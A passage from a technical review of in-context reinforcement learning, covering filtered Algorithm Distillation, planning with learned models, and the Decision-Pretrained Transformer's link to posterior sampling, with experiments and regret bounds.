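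Filtering produces a large gain when the data include random agents because it gives their histories low scores and removes many of them. These histories show no lasting improvement, and an imitator trained on them learns that an agent may keep wandering however much reward the context contains. The test favours the filter, since the researchers deliberately added the kind of bad run that its score detects.

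In Dark Room, Chen and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for Algorithm Distillation and the planning method. Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 worked better than 0, which gives stability no weight, or 1,000, which gives it almost all the weight. Even the worst setting did about as well as no filtering.

### What selection can and cannot change

PPO's runs on one task differ partly by luck. One may reach the goal in its second episode and another in its twentieth. A model can copy what the better runs do after a success, which is to return to the goal soon and stay there, but it can't copy their luck in finding the goal, because the goal is somewhere else on the next task. Filtering can improve the average learner that the model imitates by increasing the share of such runs in the data, which should make the model more likely to go back once its own context contains a reward.

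This explanation doesn't cover the gains with optimal-action labels, because those training targets were already the best actions. The filter could change only the contexts and the states in which the model had to choose an action. Histories with more rewards probably contain more information about where the goal is, which may also explain some of the gain in Algorithm Distillation.

In any given context, the best imitator of the filtered data still chooses each action with a probability that is a weighted average of its frequencies in the recorded runs. If all 100 runs take a detour to the goal, no weighting can make the direct route a training target. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked for such a ceiling by training two purely supervised models on suboptimal trajectories and testing them on the training tasks. Neither model exceeded the best return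 in its dataset. They did not test filtered Algorithm Distillation, but filtering keeps the same kind of supervised objective, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

Run and Ding warn that when tasks change partway through, a filter should keep the transitions that reveal when old context has become invalid. If the goal moves, the return drops, and an agent can use that drop to detect the change. Chen and colleagues' stability mark would count the drop against the history. The problem doesn't arise in their experiments because their tasks stay the same throughout a run.

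### One decision with a learned model

Son and colleagues call their method *Distillation for In-Context Planning*. The transformer learns to predict the recorded actions, as before, and also what followed each one: the reward $r_t$, the next observation $o_{t+1}$, and the *return-to-go* $R_t$, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta)-\sum_i\sum_t\log g_\theta(r_t,o_{t+1},R_t\mid o_t,a_t,h_{t-1})$$

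where $g_\theta$ is the probability that the transformer gives to the recorded outcome. (The paper allows the two terms to have different weights but uses equal ones.) The predictions come from the same transformer as the actions, and they depend on the history $h_{t-1}$. On a new task the model can therefore work out the rewards and the effects of actions from context. The imitation loss can come from Algorithm Distillation, from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or from the In-Context Decision Transformer (IDT), which makes one high-level decision for every ten actions.

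Suppose an agent in Dark Room is three squares from a goal that it found by chance two episodes ago. An agent that only imitates PPO might still be quite likely to walk past the goal. The planner instead considers all five moves and predicts the reward and next square for each. It adds each predicted step to a separate copy of the context, as if the step had happened. It then repeats the process from each predicted square.

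The number of paths would soon become unmanageable, so after each round the planner keeps only the ten with the highest predicted return, a procedure called *beam search*. The search stops after eight simulated steps or at the end of the episode. The agent then makes the first move of the best path and discards the rest. The real outcome enters the context, and the planner starts again at the next step.

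The full version scores a path by adding its predicted rewards so far to the predicted return-to-go. Son and colleagues found that the predicted rewards alone were enough to beat the methods without planning. But with this simpler score, most paths tie at zero in a room where only the goal gives a reward. The planner breaks ties in favour of moves that are more likely under the imitated policy, so an agent that hasn't found the goal, or is far from it, behaves much like a plain imitator.

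The procedure is simpler for the robot arm. The planner samples ten actions from the imitated policy, predicts the immediate reward of each, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Looking one step ahead can work here because Meta-World's reward is designed to guide the arm towards its goal.

### Does the learned model escape the source's inefficiency?

Son and colleagues argue that a model of the environment does not inherit the source algorithm's inefficiency. A transformer trained to predict PPO's actions is also trained to reproduce PPO's slowness. If it predicts outcomes instead, it learns how the environment responds to each action, which doesn't depend on the agent's skill. For example, a beginner's step into a wall shows that the wall blocks movement just as well as an expert's would. If the predictions are accurate, a search over them can find a direct route even though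 every recorded run took a detour, which filtering can't do.

The argument is right about the training targets, but PPO still determined which situations appeared in the transformer's training data. If PPO never gripped an object, the data contain no examples of what happens to an object in the gripper. The candidate actions for the robot arm also come from the imitated policy, so an action that PPO would almost never take is unlikely to be among the ten candidates. In Dark Room, the imitated policy still directs the search for the goal because of the rule for ties.

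Son and colleagues showed how much the source algorithm matters by replacing PPO with SAC, which they had not tuned for these tasks. Success rates on the Sweep task fell from 96% to 4% for plain IDT, and from 100% to 3% for IDT with planning. On Peg-Insert-Side they fell from 76% to 1% without planning and from 87% to 3% with it. Planning hardly helped with the SAC data, as one would expect if those data lacked the necessary experience. This suggests that the learned model does not free the agent from its source. The filtering results also suggest that the source matters, since better PPO histories raised the planner's return on the robot-arm tasks by 46.2% on average.

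The source algorithm might also distort the predictions. Son and colleagues collected their data with 100 parallel actors. If one actor walks straight to a corner it has never visited, another has probably found the goal there, so the transformer can learn to predict a reward at the end of such walks. On a new task there are no other actors, and a simulated path that happens to go straight to a corner could lead the transformer to predict a reward without evidence. Nobody has shown that this happens. Son and colleagues measured prediction error only on the source algorithm's own histories, where such a walk is a sign of a goal.

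Errors also build up, because each predicted observation is the input for the next prediction. If each simulated step has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a path of 8 steps is entirely correct about 85% of the time and one of 16 steps about 72%. The search makes this worse by choosing the path with the highest predicted return, which favours paths whose returns are overestimated. On the robot-arm task Reach, Son and colleagues found that predictions of rewards and observations became more accurate as the context grew longer. Their planner looked 8 steps ahead in Dark Room, 16 in the other two grid environments and only one on the robot arm. Because the longer plans were used only in grids with very simple rules, the experiments don't show how well a long plan would work where the predictions are less exact.

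### Margins over plain imitation

In the three grid environments, Son and colleagues' learning curves show the planning versions ahead of the same methods without planning. For the robot arm they report success rates:

| Task | Algorithm Distillation | With planning | IDT | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 86% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Push | 88% | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Pick-Place | 96% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
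| Sweep | 67% | 71% | 96% | 100% |
| Peg-Insert-Side | 73% | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Mean of all 50 tasks | 68% | 69% | 75% | 80% |

Over all 50 tasks, planning added five percentage points to IDT but only one to Algorithm Distillation. That one point is the net result of large gains and losses on individual tasks. Planning raised Algorithm Distillation's success rate from 8% to 52% on Hammer and from 0% to 28% on Assembly, but lowered it from 88% to 42% on Coffee-Pull and from 76% to 30% on Dial-Turn. One possible reason is that the planner pursues immediate reward, which isn't the same as success.

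The gain from planning was larger on ML10, a harder benchmark with ten kinds of training task and five different kinds of test task. IDT succeeded 36.7% of the time without planning and 46.9% with it. Son and colleagues also stress that their method needed few environment steps. It used at most 200,000 on ML1, compared with 10 million or more for most earlier methods, and 500,000 on ML10, compared with 350 million. These counts can't include the PPO runs that produced the training data, since each run took a million steps.

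Both papers measure their gains against other in-context learners, so neither shows that its method outperforms the source algorithm. Planning could in principle produce a better policy than any in the data, but these results don't show that it did.

Liu and colleagues reran Algorithm Distillation and the planning method on their own suboptimal datasets, as baselines for a competing method that learns action values. Planning earned higher returns in Dark Room (59.8 against 42.7) and with Ant-Dir's four-legged robot (745 against 215), but lower returns on Push (487 against 605) and Pick-Place (249 against 370). The Dark Room data mixed optimal and random actions and did not come from real learning histories, which may have put Algorithm Distillation at a disadvantage there.

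### Candidates, depth and cost

To check that the gain came from planning, Son and colleagues trained the model to predict outcomes but let it act without using the predictions. It did about as well as a model that wasn't trained to predict outcomes. Larger searches helped up to about ten paths in Dark Room or ten sampled actions on Reach, but very little beyond that.

*Distillation for In-Context Planning* did not vary how far ahead its planner looks. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did, using a related planner for simulated robots subject to hidden forces. The planner treats three consecutive actions as one unit and uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which averages over many simulated futures. Removing the search lowered performance at every context length, though less in environments without random disturbances. Looking one unit ahead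 helped, and looking two units ahead (six actions) helped considerably more. At that depth, a model with a context of 6 units matched one with a context of 12. The search also favours actions to which the transformer assigns a high probability given the data, which keeps it in regions where the predictions are more reliable. These agents adapt to a hidden force and do not imitate a learning process, so the best depth for *Distillation for In-Context Planning* may be different.

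Planning takes much more computation per action. In Dark Room, Son and colleagues report about 6 million arithmetic operations for Algorithm Distillation without planning and 2 billion with it. In Dark Key-to-Door, the figures are 20 million and 18 billion. They consider the extra computation negligible on a modern graphics processor, although they also list it as a limitation. For IDT on the robot arm, planning raised the number of operations only from 3 million to 15 million. Luo and colleagues found that, with 32 candidate actions and a depth of nine units, a decision took about 0.09 seconds with a context of one unit and 0.35 seconds with a context of twelve.

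## The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: optimal-action labels and posterior sampling

A model built on Algorithm Distillation trains on the actions its source took, even with filtering or planning. Lee and colleagues' *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* instead uses recorded play only as evidence about the task. From that record, it learns to predict the best action on the task, whether or not the action appears in the record.

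### Random play with expert answers

To make one training example, Lee and colleagues draw a task $\tau$ at random and collect a dataset $D$ of $n$ transitions from it. Each transition holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. They then choose a *query state* $s_q$ separately and label it with $a^\star$, the action that the optimal policy for $\tau$ takes in that state. The transformer $M_\theta$ receives the query state and the dataset, and outputs a probability for each action. Outer training minimises

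$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log M_\theta\left(a^\star\mid s_q,D_j\right)\right]$$

where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ transitions. One example therefore asks for the same answer after one transition, after two, and so on up to $n$, so the model practises with short records as well as long ones.

The label can come from a source other than the agent in the record. For Dark Room, Lee and colleagues collected 100-step records of an agent moving at random. The labels came from a rule that uses the goal's true position to move up or down to the goal's row, then left or right to its column. The label therefore always points to the goal, even when the recorded agent never finds it.

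Lee and colleagues train the model to predict an expert's action even when the record it is given is full of failures. Laskin and colleagues' expert-only data, by contrast, contained no searching or failure.

The order of the transitions usually doesn't matter either. A step into an empty square rules out that square whether it was the first step or the ninetieth. Lee and colleagues leave out the positional encoding, which would give the transformer each transition's place in the sequence, and in the ordinary bandit experiments they also shuffle the records. This training doesn't require learning histories, and the data may never show an agent improving.

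There are two ways to use the trained model on a new task. *Offline*, it receives a fixed record that someone else collected and takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. *Online*, it starts with an empty record, samples each action from its predicted probabilities, and adds every finished episode to the record.

### Why the model explores

Every label is the best action for its task, so the labels never demonstrate exploration. The model still explores because its prediction of the label is uncertain.

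Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, the other does so with probability 0.2, and each arm is equally likely to be the better one. The record contains one pull of the left arm, which gave a reward of 1. In 40% of all tasks (half of 0.8), the left arm is the better one and its pull gives a reward. In 10% (half of 0.2), it is the worse one and its pull gives a reward. So 80% of the training examples with this record have the label "left".

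The model can't distinguish these examples, and its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the label frequencies. If it gives the left arm a probability of 0.8, its average loss is 0.50. A probability of 0.5 would raise that to 0.69, and 0.99 would raise it to 0.93, because the 20% of examples labelled "right" would each incur a large loss.

At the next pull, the left arm pays with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the right arm with probability 0.32. The average reward depends on how the agent uses the model:

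| How the agent chooses | Probability of pulling left | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the model | 0.8 | 0.608 |
| Takes the model's most likely action | 1 | 0.68 |
| Clones the random data | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The clone's predictions don't depend on the reward because the random player's choices didn't. The model trained on labels uses the reward, even though reward is not in its loss, because it helps predict the label. If the left arm gives a reward again, the model's probability that this arm is optimal rises to 0.94, and after a third reward it rises to 0.98. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities therefore tries the right arm less and less often.

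In this example, posterior sampling lowers expected reward by 0.072 per pull and has no benefit. A pull of the right arm that yields no reward is exactly as informative as a pull of the left arm that yields one, so an agent that always pulls the arm more likely to be better learns just as fast.

An agent that always takes the action most likely to be optimal can fail to explore. Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in every task, while the right arm does so with probability 0.8 in 40% of tasks and 0.1 in the rest. Before the first pull, the most likely optimal-action label is "left". An agent that takes the most likely action pulls left, learns nothing about the task from the result, and keeps pulling left. In 40% of tasks, this loses an average of 0.3 reward per pull. An agent that samples its action instead has a 40% chance of trying the right arm on its first pull,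 and soon finds out which kind of task it has.

How much the model explores depends on its uncertainty about the optimal action, regardless of how useful exploring would be. With one pull left, when new information is useless, it would still spread its probability in the same way. RL² is trained on total reward and can in principle learn to stop exploring near the end. The low value of information near the end of a run helps explain why greedier play can do better over short runs. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) reports that transformers trained on optimal actions played more greedily than UCB and Thompson sampling over 50 steps or fewer, and had much lower regret. It also warns that such models may explore too little.

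### Drawing a task and acting on it

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, means choosing each arm with the probability that it is the best one. The agent usually does this by keeping a probability distribution over the possible tasks, drawing one task from it, and pulling the arm that would be best in that task. *Posterior sampling* extends this to tasks with many states. The agent draws a task from its current beliefs, follows that task's optimal policy for a whole episode, and then updates its beliefs with what it observed. The draws vary a lot at first and become more similar as the agent gathers evidence.

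Posterior sampling has good regret guarantees, but for most tasks the distribution is too expensive to compute. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns the result directly. Its best possible prediction is

$$M_\theta(a\mid s,D)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^\star_\tau(a\mid s)$$

where $P(\tau\mid D)$ is the probability of task $\tau$ given the record and $\pi^\star_\tau$ is the optimal policy for $\tau$. This is Ma and colleagues' formula for the best imitator of a source algorithm, with the source's action replaced by the optimal one. Sampling an action from this sum gives the same result as drawing a task and taking its best action. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, describe the trained model in these terms, as implicitly forming beliefs about the task, drawing one task and following its optimal policy.

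The match with posterior sampling is exact for bandits, since every episode is a single pull. It is not exact in longer episodes, because posterior sampling draws one task per episode, while a model that samples every action separately in effect draws a new task at each step.

For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor, with the goal ten squares away and equally likely to be at either end. An agent using posterior sampling picks an end and walks there in ten steps. An agent that samples each move separately goes left or right with equal probability every time, and needs 100 steps on average to reach an end.

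### Theorem 1 and its proof

Lee and colleagues' main theoretical result is about a modified procedure that removes this difference. During outer training, the model also receives a sequence $\xi$ of other states from the same task, each with its optimal action. At test time, $\xi$ contains the states the agent has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there. The model therefore treats the agent's earlier actions as if they were optimal. In the corridor, if the agent's first step is to the left, $\xi$ then contains a "left" label, which would be optimal only if the goal were on the left, so the model keeps going left.

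Theorem 1 says that under this procedure the model and posterior sampling behave identically. For any task and any record $D$, they produce every possible sequence of states and actions in an episode with the same probability. Posterior sampling must start from the right prior, which is the distribution of tasks in the outer training. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model fits the training distribution exactly, for every query state, record and sequence $\xi$.
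- The training data have enough support, so that every probability the model needs is well defined.
- The recorded actions depend only on what the recorded agent had observed, and not on any other knowledge of the task. Lee and colleagues call such data *compliant*.

The proof begins with the beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task given a record is

$$P(\tau\mid D)\propto P(\tau)\prod_{j=1}^{n}R_\tau(r_j\mid s_j,a_j)\,T_\tau(s'_j\mid s_j,a_j)\,q(a_j\mid s_j,D_{j-1})$$

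where $R_\tau$ and $T_\tau$ give the probabilities of the reward and the next state, and $q$ is the rule by which the recorded agent chose its actions. If the data are compliant, $q$ has the same value for every task, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is the distribution that posterior sampling uses.

The first action of an episode then has the same distribution in both procedures, namely the sum over tasks given above. For later actions the proof uses induction. Suppose that both procedures have produced the same states and actions so far. In posterior sampling, the earlier actions reveal something about which task the agent drew, and the probability of each task is now proportional to

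$$P(\tau\mid D)\prod_{i}\pi^\star_\tau(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The modified model computes the same quantity, since it reads those actions as optimal labels, so the next action also has the same distribution. The next state does too, because the real task determines it in both cases.

The modified and original procedures are identical for bandits, where $\xi$ is always empty. In their multi-step experiments, Lee and colleagues used the original procedure, which they describe as a convenient approximation, so Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply to their Dark Room results.

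Exact fit is the strongest of the assumptions. To justify it, Lee and colleagues cite a result that the squared error of the best-fitting model shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ with $N$ training examples. But that result averages the error over the training records, and an online agent produces its own records. If the training records come from a random player, few will show one arm pulled 50 times in a row, but the model will produce such records once it finds a good arm. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* proposes adding sequences generated by the transformer to the training data. Whether trained models do posterior sampling is a separate empirical question. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found violations of necessary conditions for posterior sampling even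 in models that performed about as well as Thompson sampling.

### Why the data collector drops out

Because $q$ cancels, Lee and colleagues show in Proposition 6.4 that two compliant data collectors lead to the same trained model if they can produce the same set of records and the model fits the data exactly. For example, a random player and a skilled bandit algorithm would lead to the same model. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) also finds that the target of this kind of training does not depend on the algorithm that collected the context.

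Algorithm Distillation trains the model to predict $q$, so the model will play badly if the player did. With optimal-action labels, the player only determines which evidence appears in the record.

The proposition fails when the player knows something about the task that isn't in the record. In the earlier example with two arms that pay with probability 0.8 and 0.2, the record might contain one pull of the left arm that did not pay. If the player chose at random, the left arm is the better one with probability 0.2. If the player knew which arm was better and picked it 90% of the time, that probability is 0.69, because the choice of arm is stronger evidence than the missing reward.

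Lee and colleagues observed this effect when they mixed optimal actions into the training records of a second bandit model. Given fixed records, this model behaved like the lower confidence bound rule, a cautious variant of UCB that subtracts the bonus from an arm's average reward instead of adding it. The rule favours arms with many pulls, so it suits records made partly by experts, who pull good arms more often. The first model, trained on records without this bias, still resembled Thompson sampling.

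The condition that both collectors can produce the same records also matters, because if a player never pulls the third arm, the model never learns what a reward from that arm implies. With limited data, the model will be worse at interpreting records that its collector rarely produces. Proposition 6.4 assumes perfect training, so it doesn't imply that every collector is equally good in practice.

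### What the regret bounds prove

Since the model matches posterior sampling under these assumptions, it inherits the regret bounds that others had already proved for posterior sampling. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, Lee and colleagues show that its expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most on the order of

$$\mathcal{C}\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. $\mathcal{C}$ limits how much more common any task may be in testing than it was in training. If the test tasks include one that never occurred in training, no finite $\mathcal{C}$ exists and the bound says nothing.

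The regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average regret per episode goes to zero, but slowly. In Dark Room, with 100 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, the bound is about 1.4 million for 40 episodes. An agent that never found the goal would have a regret of less than 4,000. The bound only falls below the regret of such an agent after about 5 million episodes, so it can't explain success in the first 40.

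A second corollary, about outperforming the source of the data, applies to *linear bandits*. In a linear bandit, every arm has a fixed list of $d$ features and each task has its own $d$ weights. An arm's mean reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the task's corresponding weight. Arms with similar features therefore have similar mean rewards, and pulling one arm gives information about all the others.

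Suppose that ordinary Thompson sampling, which treats the arms as unrelated, collects the records. Its upper bound on regret over $K$ pulls is about $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|K}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of arms. A model trained on those records with optimal-action labels has an upper bound of about $d\sqrt{K}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10,000 arms and 5 features, the bounds are about $100\sqrt{K}$ for Thompson sampling and $5\sqrt{K}$ for the model. The model does not need to be told the features, because it can learn which arms tend to be good together from how rewards relate to labels across many tasks.

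The corollary gives a reason to expect the model to learn faster than the algorithm that generated its data, but experiments have to show whether it does. Lee and colleagues describe the corollary as a proof that the model can learn faster, but both expressions are upper bounds, and Thompson sampling's regret on these tasks might be far below its own bound. The model's bound is also lower only when there are few features relative to the number of arms. With 10 arms and 4 features, it is higher than Thompson sampling's.

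### Bandits with and without hidden structure

Lee and colleagues' ordinary bandits had 5 arms, with mean rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and random noise added to every reward. The records came from a player that chose arms with random frequencies and sometimes strongly favoured one arm regardless of its rewards. The trained model had about the same regret as UCB and Thompson sampling when tested online for 500 pulls on each of 200 new tasks. It was also robust to noise levels absent from training and to a switch from continuous rewards to rewards of 0 or 1.

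In the offline test, the model read a randomly collected record and had to name the best arm. It did much better than choosing the arm with the highest average, a method that sometimes picks an arm whose average is high only because of a few lucky pulls. It also matched Thompson sampling, which is the most one could expect, since Thompson sampling was given the mean and variance of the arms' rewards and the amount of noise, while the model had to learn these from its training examples. The model easily outperformed the player that collected its data, but that player wasn't choosing arms to earn reward.

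The linear bandits are a more demanding test because a competent algorithm generated the data. Each task had 10 arms with 2 features each, and these features stayed the same across tasks. Lee and colleagues collected 200-pull records with ordinary Thompson sampling and trained the model on a million examples. They compared it with LinUCB, a version of UCB that is given the arms' features.

On 200 new tasks, the model's regret was close to LinUCB's and well below Thompson sampling's. The paper shows this as curves and gives no ratio. If the bounds were equally tight, Thompson sampling should have about 1.6 times the model's regret ($\sqrt{10}$ against 2).

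Here the model did achieve lower regret than Thompson sampling, the algorithm that collected its data. Thompson sampling chose its pulls from the record alone, so by Ma and colleagues' formula, a model that imitated it perfectly would only have matched its regret. The data were the same kind of learning histories that Algorithm Distillation uses, but using the best arm as the label, instead of the recorded action, let the model use a regularity that Thompson sampling had ignored.

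The comparison favours the model in that Thompson sampling started each task with no information about how the arms were related, while the model had trained on a million examples from the same family of tasks. LinUCB is the fairer comparison, and the model didn't outperform it.

### Dark Room from random records

On the 20 held-out goals of Lee and colleagues' Dark Room, the model earned an average return of 61.5 when given a record of 100 random steps. These records had an average total reward of 1.1. The best possible return averages about 92 over all goals, since the agent starts in a corner and needs nine steps on average to reach the goal. When the record included a step onto the goal, the model walked straight there. Many records included no such step, because a random walker that reaches the goal often stays on it or returns soon, which concentrates the rewards in fewer records. A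 record without any reward only rules out the squares visited. With a record from an expert, the model's return was close to optimal.

Algorithm Distillation also did well with expert records, but worse with random ones. Lee and colleagues explain that its model is trained to play somewhat better than the play in its context, and somewhat better than random still isn't very good. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained to go directly to the best action the evidence supports.

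Working online with no initial data from the new rooms, the model solved them faster than Algorithm Distillation and reached a higher final return than RL², which had four episodes to adapt. PPO made no significant progress in 40 episodes (4,000 steps). Lee and colleagues report that PPO needs about 100,000 steps to learn one room.

In the permuted room, where the agent must find out how each action moves it, the model reached the optimal return on all 20 new permutations after reading 100 recorded steps. It also did well in Miniworld, a three-dimensional room with a coloured box in each corner, where it saw only small images and had to find out which colour was rewarded. All four Miniworld tasks occurred in training, so this experiment tests whether the method works with images but not whether it generalises.

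Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine parts of different routes, which is called *stitching*. They set up a room with three possible tasks and trained the model on expert demonstrations of two of them. At test time, the model received demonstrations of the same two tasks and had to solve the third. It produced a route to the third goal that neither demonstration contained. Copying either demonstration would have failed, so this is an example of a policy better than any in the record. They illustrate the result with one route and give no success rate, and the missing piece is easy to supply in an empty grid.

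### Labels from trained agents

The optimal action is unknown for most tasks, so Lee and colleagues tried labels from ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a PPO agent on each of the 80 training rooms for 1,000 episodes, used its saved episodes as records, and took the labels from the final agent. The resulting model did about as well as the one trained with optimal-action labels. Combining PPO labels with random records made performance slightly worse in some settings.

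The records and labels both came from the PPO runs, so Lee and colleagues could train Algorithm Distillation on the same data. The model with PPO labels did better, both online and with fixed records. Extra information about the tasks can't explain the difference, since both methods used only what PPO had gathered.

The difference is how far ahead the training target lies. Lee and colleagues' version of Algorithm Distillation predicts what PPO did a fixed number of episodes later. They tried gaps of 10, 50 and 100 episodes, and 100 worked best in Dark Room. Labels from the final agent move the target to the end of the run, so the model reads an early, low-scoring episode and has to predict what PPO would do in the query state after 1,000 episodes of training. It can't repeat that training, so it must infer as much as possible from the limited data it has. Subsampling had the same effect on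 a smaller scale.

The margin might have been smaller with a longer context. Lee and colleagues gave both methods a context of 100 steps, which is one Dark Room episode. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer can use any 100 transitions, but Laskin and colleagues found that Algorithm Distillation needs two to four episodes in context to come close to optimal behaviour.

The records in this experiment also break the compliance assumption, because PPO's behaviour in a saved episode depends on hundreds of earlier episodes that the record leaves out. A single actor's record similarly left out the other actors' experience. The good results suggest that the violation did little harm in Dark Room, but Theorem 1 and Proposition 6.4 don't cover this case.

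In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) used labels from trained agents on a much larger scale. Their training data cover 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving, and heating and cooling buildings. For each task, they added noise to a demonstrator's actions to get records of varying quality, then labelled the states with the demonstrator's own actions. Their 928-million-parameter model generates continuous actions with flow matching, which can represent several distinct good actions where a simpler model might blend them into a bad one.

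Polubarov and colleagues measured performance on a scale where random play scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%. On held-out tasks, with up to 2,500 demonstrated transitions in context, the model scored 102% in driving, 100% and 92% in two control domains and 78% in managing energy use in buildings. They also report gains of 4%, 17% and 63% in three domains over Vintix, their earlier model, which used Algorithm Distillation. The new model also had 3.2 times as much data and a different way of producing actions, so this comparison isolates the effect of the training method less well than Lee and colleagues' does.

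The model should score about 100% because it is trained to predict the demonstrator's actions. It learns to match the demonstrator on a new task with very little experience, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing better. When it started without demonstrations, it did as well as with them in eight of the ten domains but worse in the two hardest, both robot manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploiting what they know but still limited at exploring.

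### How much of the gain is in the labels

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer outperforms its data only if the optimal-action labels don't count as data. In Dark Room, its return of 61.5 is far above the 1.1 in the random records. But the training set also labeled every query state with a correct direction to the goal, even when the recorded agent never came near the goal. The labels for one training room can be combined into an optimal policy without using the rewards. If the labels count as data, the best policy in the data is therefore optimal, and the model falls short of it.

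The labels alone can't account for the result, because the model had seen no labels for the goals in the 20 test rooms and had to find those goals from the record. In the training rooms, it learned a rule for turning evidence into action, such as going to the square where a reward appeared. The labels made that rule easy to learn because they directly showed the right response to each piece of evidence. A model that imitates learning histories has to learn the rule from behaviour that follows it slowly and imperfectly.

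The experiments separate these contributions fairly well. In the linear bandits, a good algorithm produced the records, and the labels added the identity of the best arm, which that algorithm was still trying to find. In the experiment with PPO labels, the labels came from the same runs as the records. The gain over Algorithm Distillation remained, so the labels don't have to come from perfect knowledge of the task, as long as they reflect much more experience than the context contains.

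In Dark Room, that experience took 100,000 steps of PPO in each of 80 rooms, or 8 million steps in total. The resulting model learns a new room in a few thousand steps. An ordinary algorithm can't label training tasks that it can't solve. PPO's labels would also include PPO's mistakes, so a model that predicted them perfectly would end up with the same final performance as PPO, only much sooner. Lee and colleagues' results with PPO labels therefore show faster learning but not a better final policy than PPO's.

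Dong and colleagues treat the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as an oracle, a baseline with privileged information, because its optimal-action labels are so hard to obtain. Yet one of their methods, which learns from preferences between actions without rewards or optimal-action labels, outperformed it on a robot-arm task. They suggest that a single correct action is a less informative target when actions are continuous. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) keeps Lee and colleagues' architecture but trains it on suboptimal data.

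## How closely trained models follow the posterior-sampling theory

Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1 proves the posterior-sampling account only for a perfectly fitted model, although Dong and colleagues call the account rigorously proved. Other researchers have bounded the error of an imperfect fit and tested whether trained models behave like posterior samplers.

### One framework for both training methods

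Lin, Bai and Mei's *Transformers as Decision Makers* treats Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as versions of one procedure. A *context algorithm* fills the training records, and an *expert* labels each step with an action. The expert may know the task $M$ and may see the whole record $D_T$, including what happened after the step it labels. The transformer sees only the earlier part, $D_{t-1}$, and the current state $s_t$. Its best prediction is the expert's action averaged over everything it can't see:

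$$\bar E(a\mid D_{t-1},s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[E_t(a\mid D_T,M)\mid D_{t-1},s_t\right]$$

Here $E_t(a\mid D_T,M)$ is the probability that the expert picks action $a$ at step $t$. In Algorithm Distillation, the expert is the source algorithm. If that algorithm uses only the record so far, the average is the algorithm's own rule. With optimal-action labels, the expert has access to the task, and the average is Thompson sampling.

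The framework also covers an expert that isn't given the task and estimates the best action from the whole record. In a bandit, it might label every step of a 200-pull record with the arm it estimates to be best after all 200 pulls. Lin, Bai and Mei show that the model still approximates Thompson sampling if these labels are distributed like draws from the posterior given the full record. Always choosing the arm with the highest average reward would not meet that condition unless the record left little doubt about the best arm.

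### The error bound

Their main theorem compares the trained model with $\bar E$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected total rewards of the two over $T$ rounds differ by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training records, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class of networks, and $c$ is a constant. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best network in the class is from $\bar E$. More records shrink the first term in the brackets, and a more expressive network can shrink $\varepsilon$, at the cost of a larger $\mathcal N$.

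The factor $\mathcal R$, the *distribution ratio*, measures the mismatch between the algorithm to be imitated and the context algorithm, whose action probabilities are written $C$:

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb{E}_{\bar E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\bar E(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{C(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right]$$

The average is over the records that $\bar E$ would produce if it made the choices itself. A good imitator produces similar records at test time, and $\mathcal R$ is large when such records are rare in the training data. In Algorithm Distillation, the two algorithms are the same, so $\mathcal R=1$.

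Suppose the algorithm to be imitated picks one of two arms 90% of the time, while the context algorithm picks each arm half the time. Each round multiplies the ratio $\mathcal R$ by 0.9 × 0.9/0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1/0.5 = 1.64, so $\mathcal R$ is about 141 after 10 rounds, 19,800 after 20, and 55 billion after 50. The bound multiplies $\sqrt{\mathcal R}$ by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training records. Keeping that product as small at 50 rounds as it would be without the mismatch would therefore require about 55 billion times as many records.

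The bound is loose even when $\mathcal R=1$. For a linear bandit with 10 arms, 5 features and 200 rounds, the estimate of $\log\mathcal N$ in *Transformers as Decision Makers* is around $3\times10^{12}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bringing the bound below one unit of reward per round would take about $10^{17}$ records. Lin, Bai and Mei used 100,000 records in their experiment on a problem of this size, and the model that imitated LinUCB had nearly the same regret as LinUCB. So the theorem helps identify what can go wrong, but it doesn't explain why training worked so well.

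### Records that the model will produce itself

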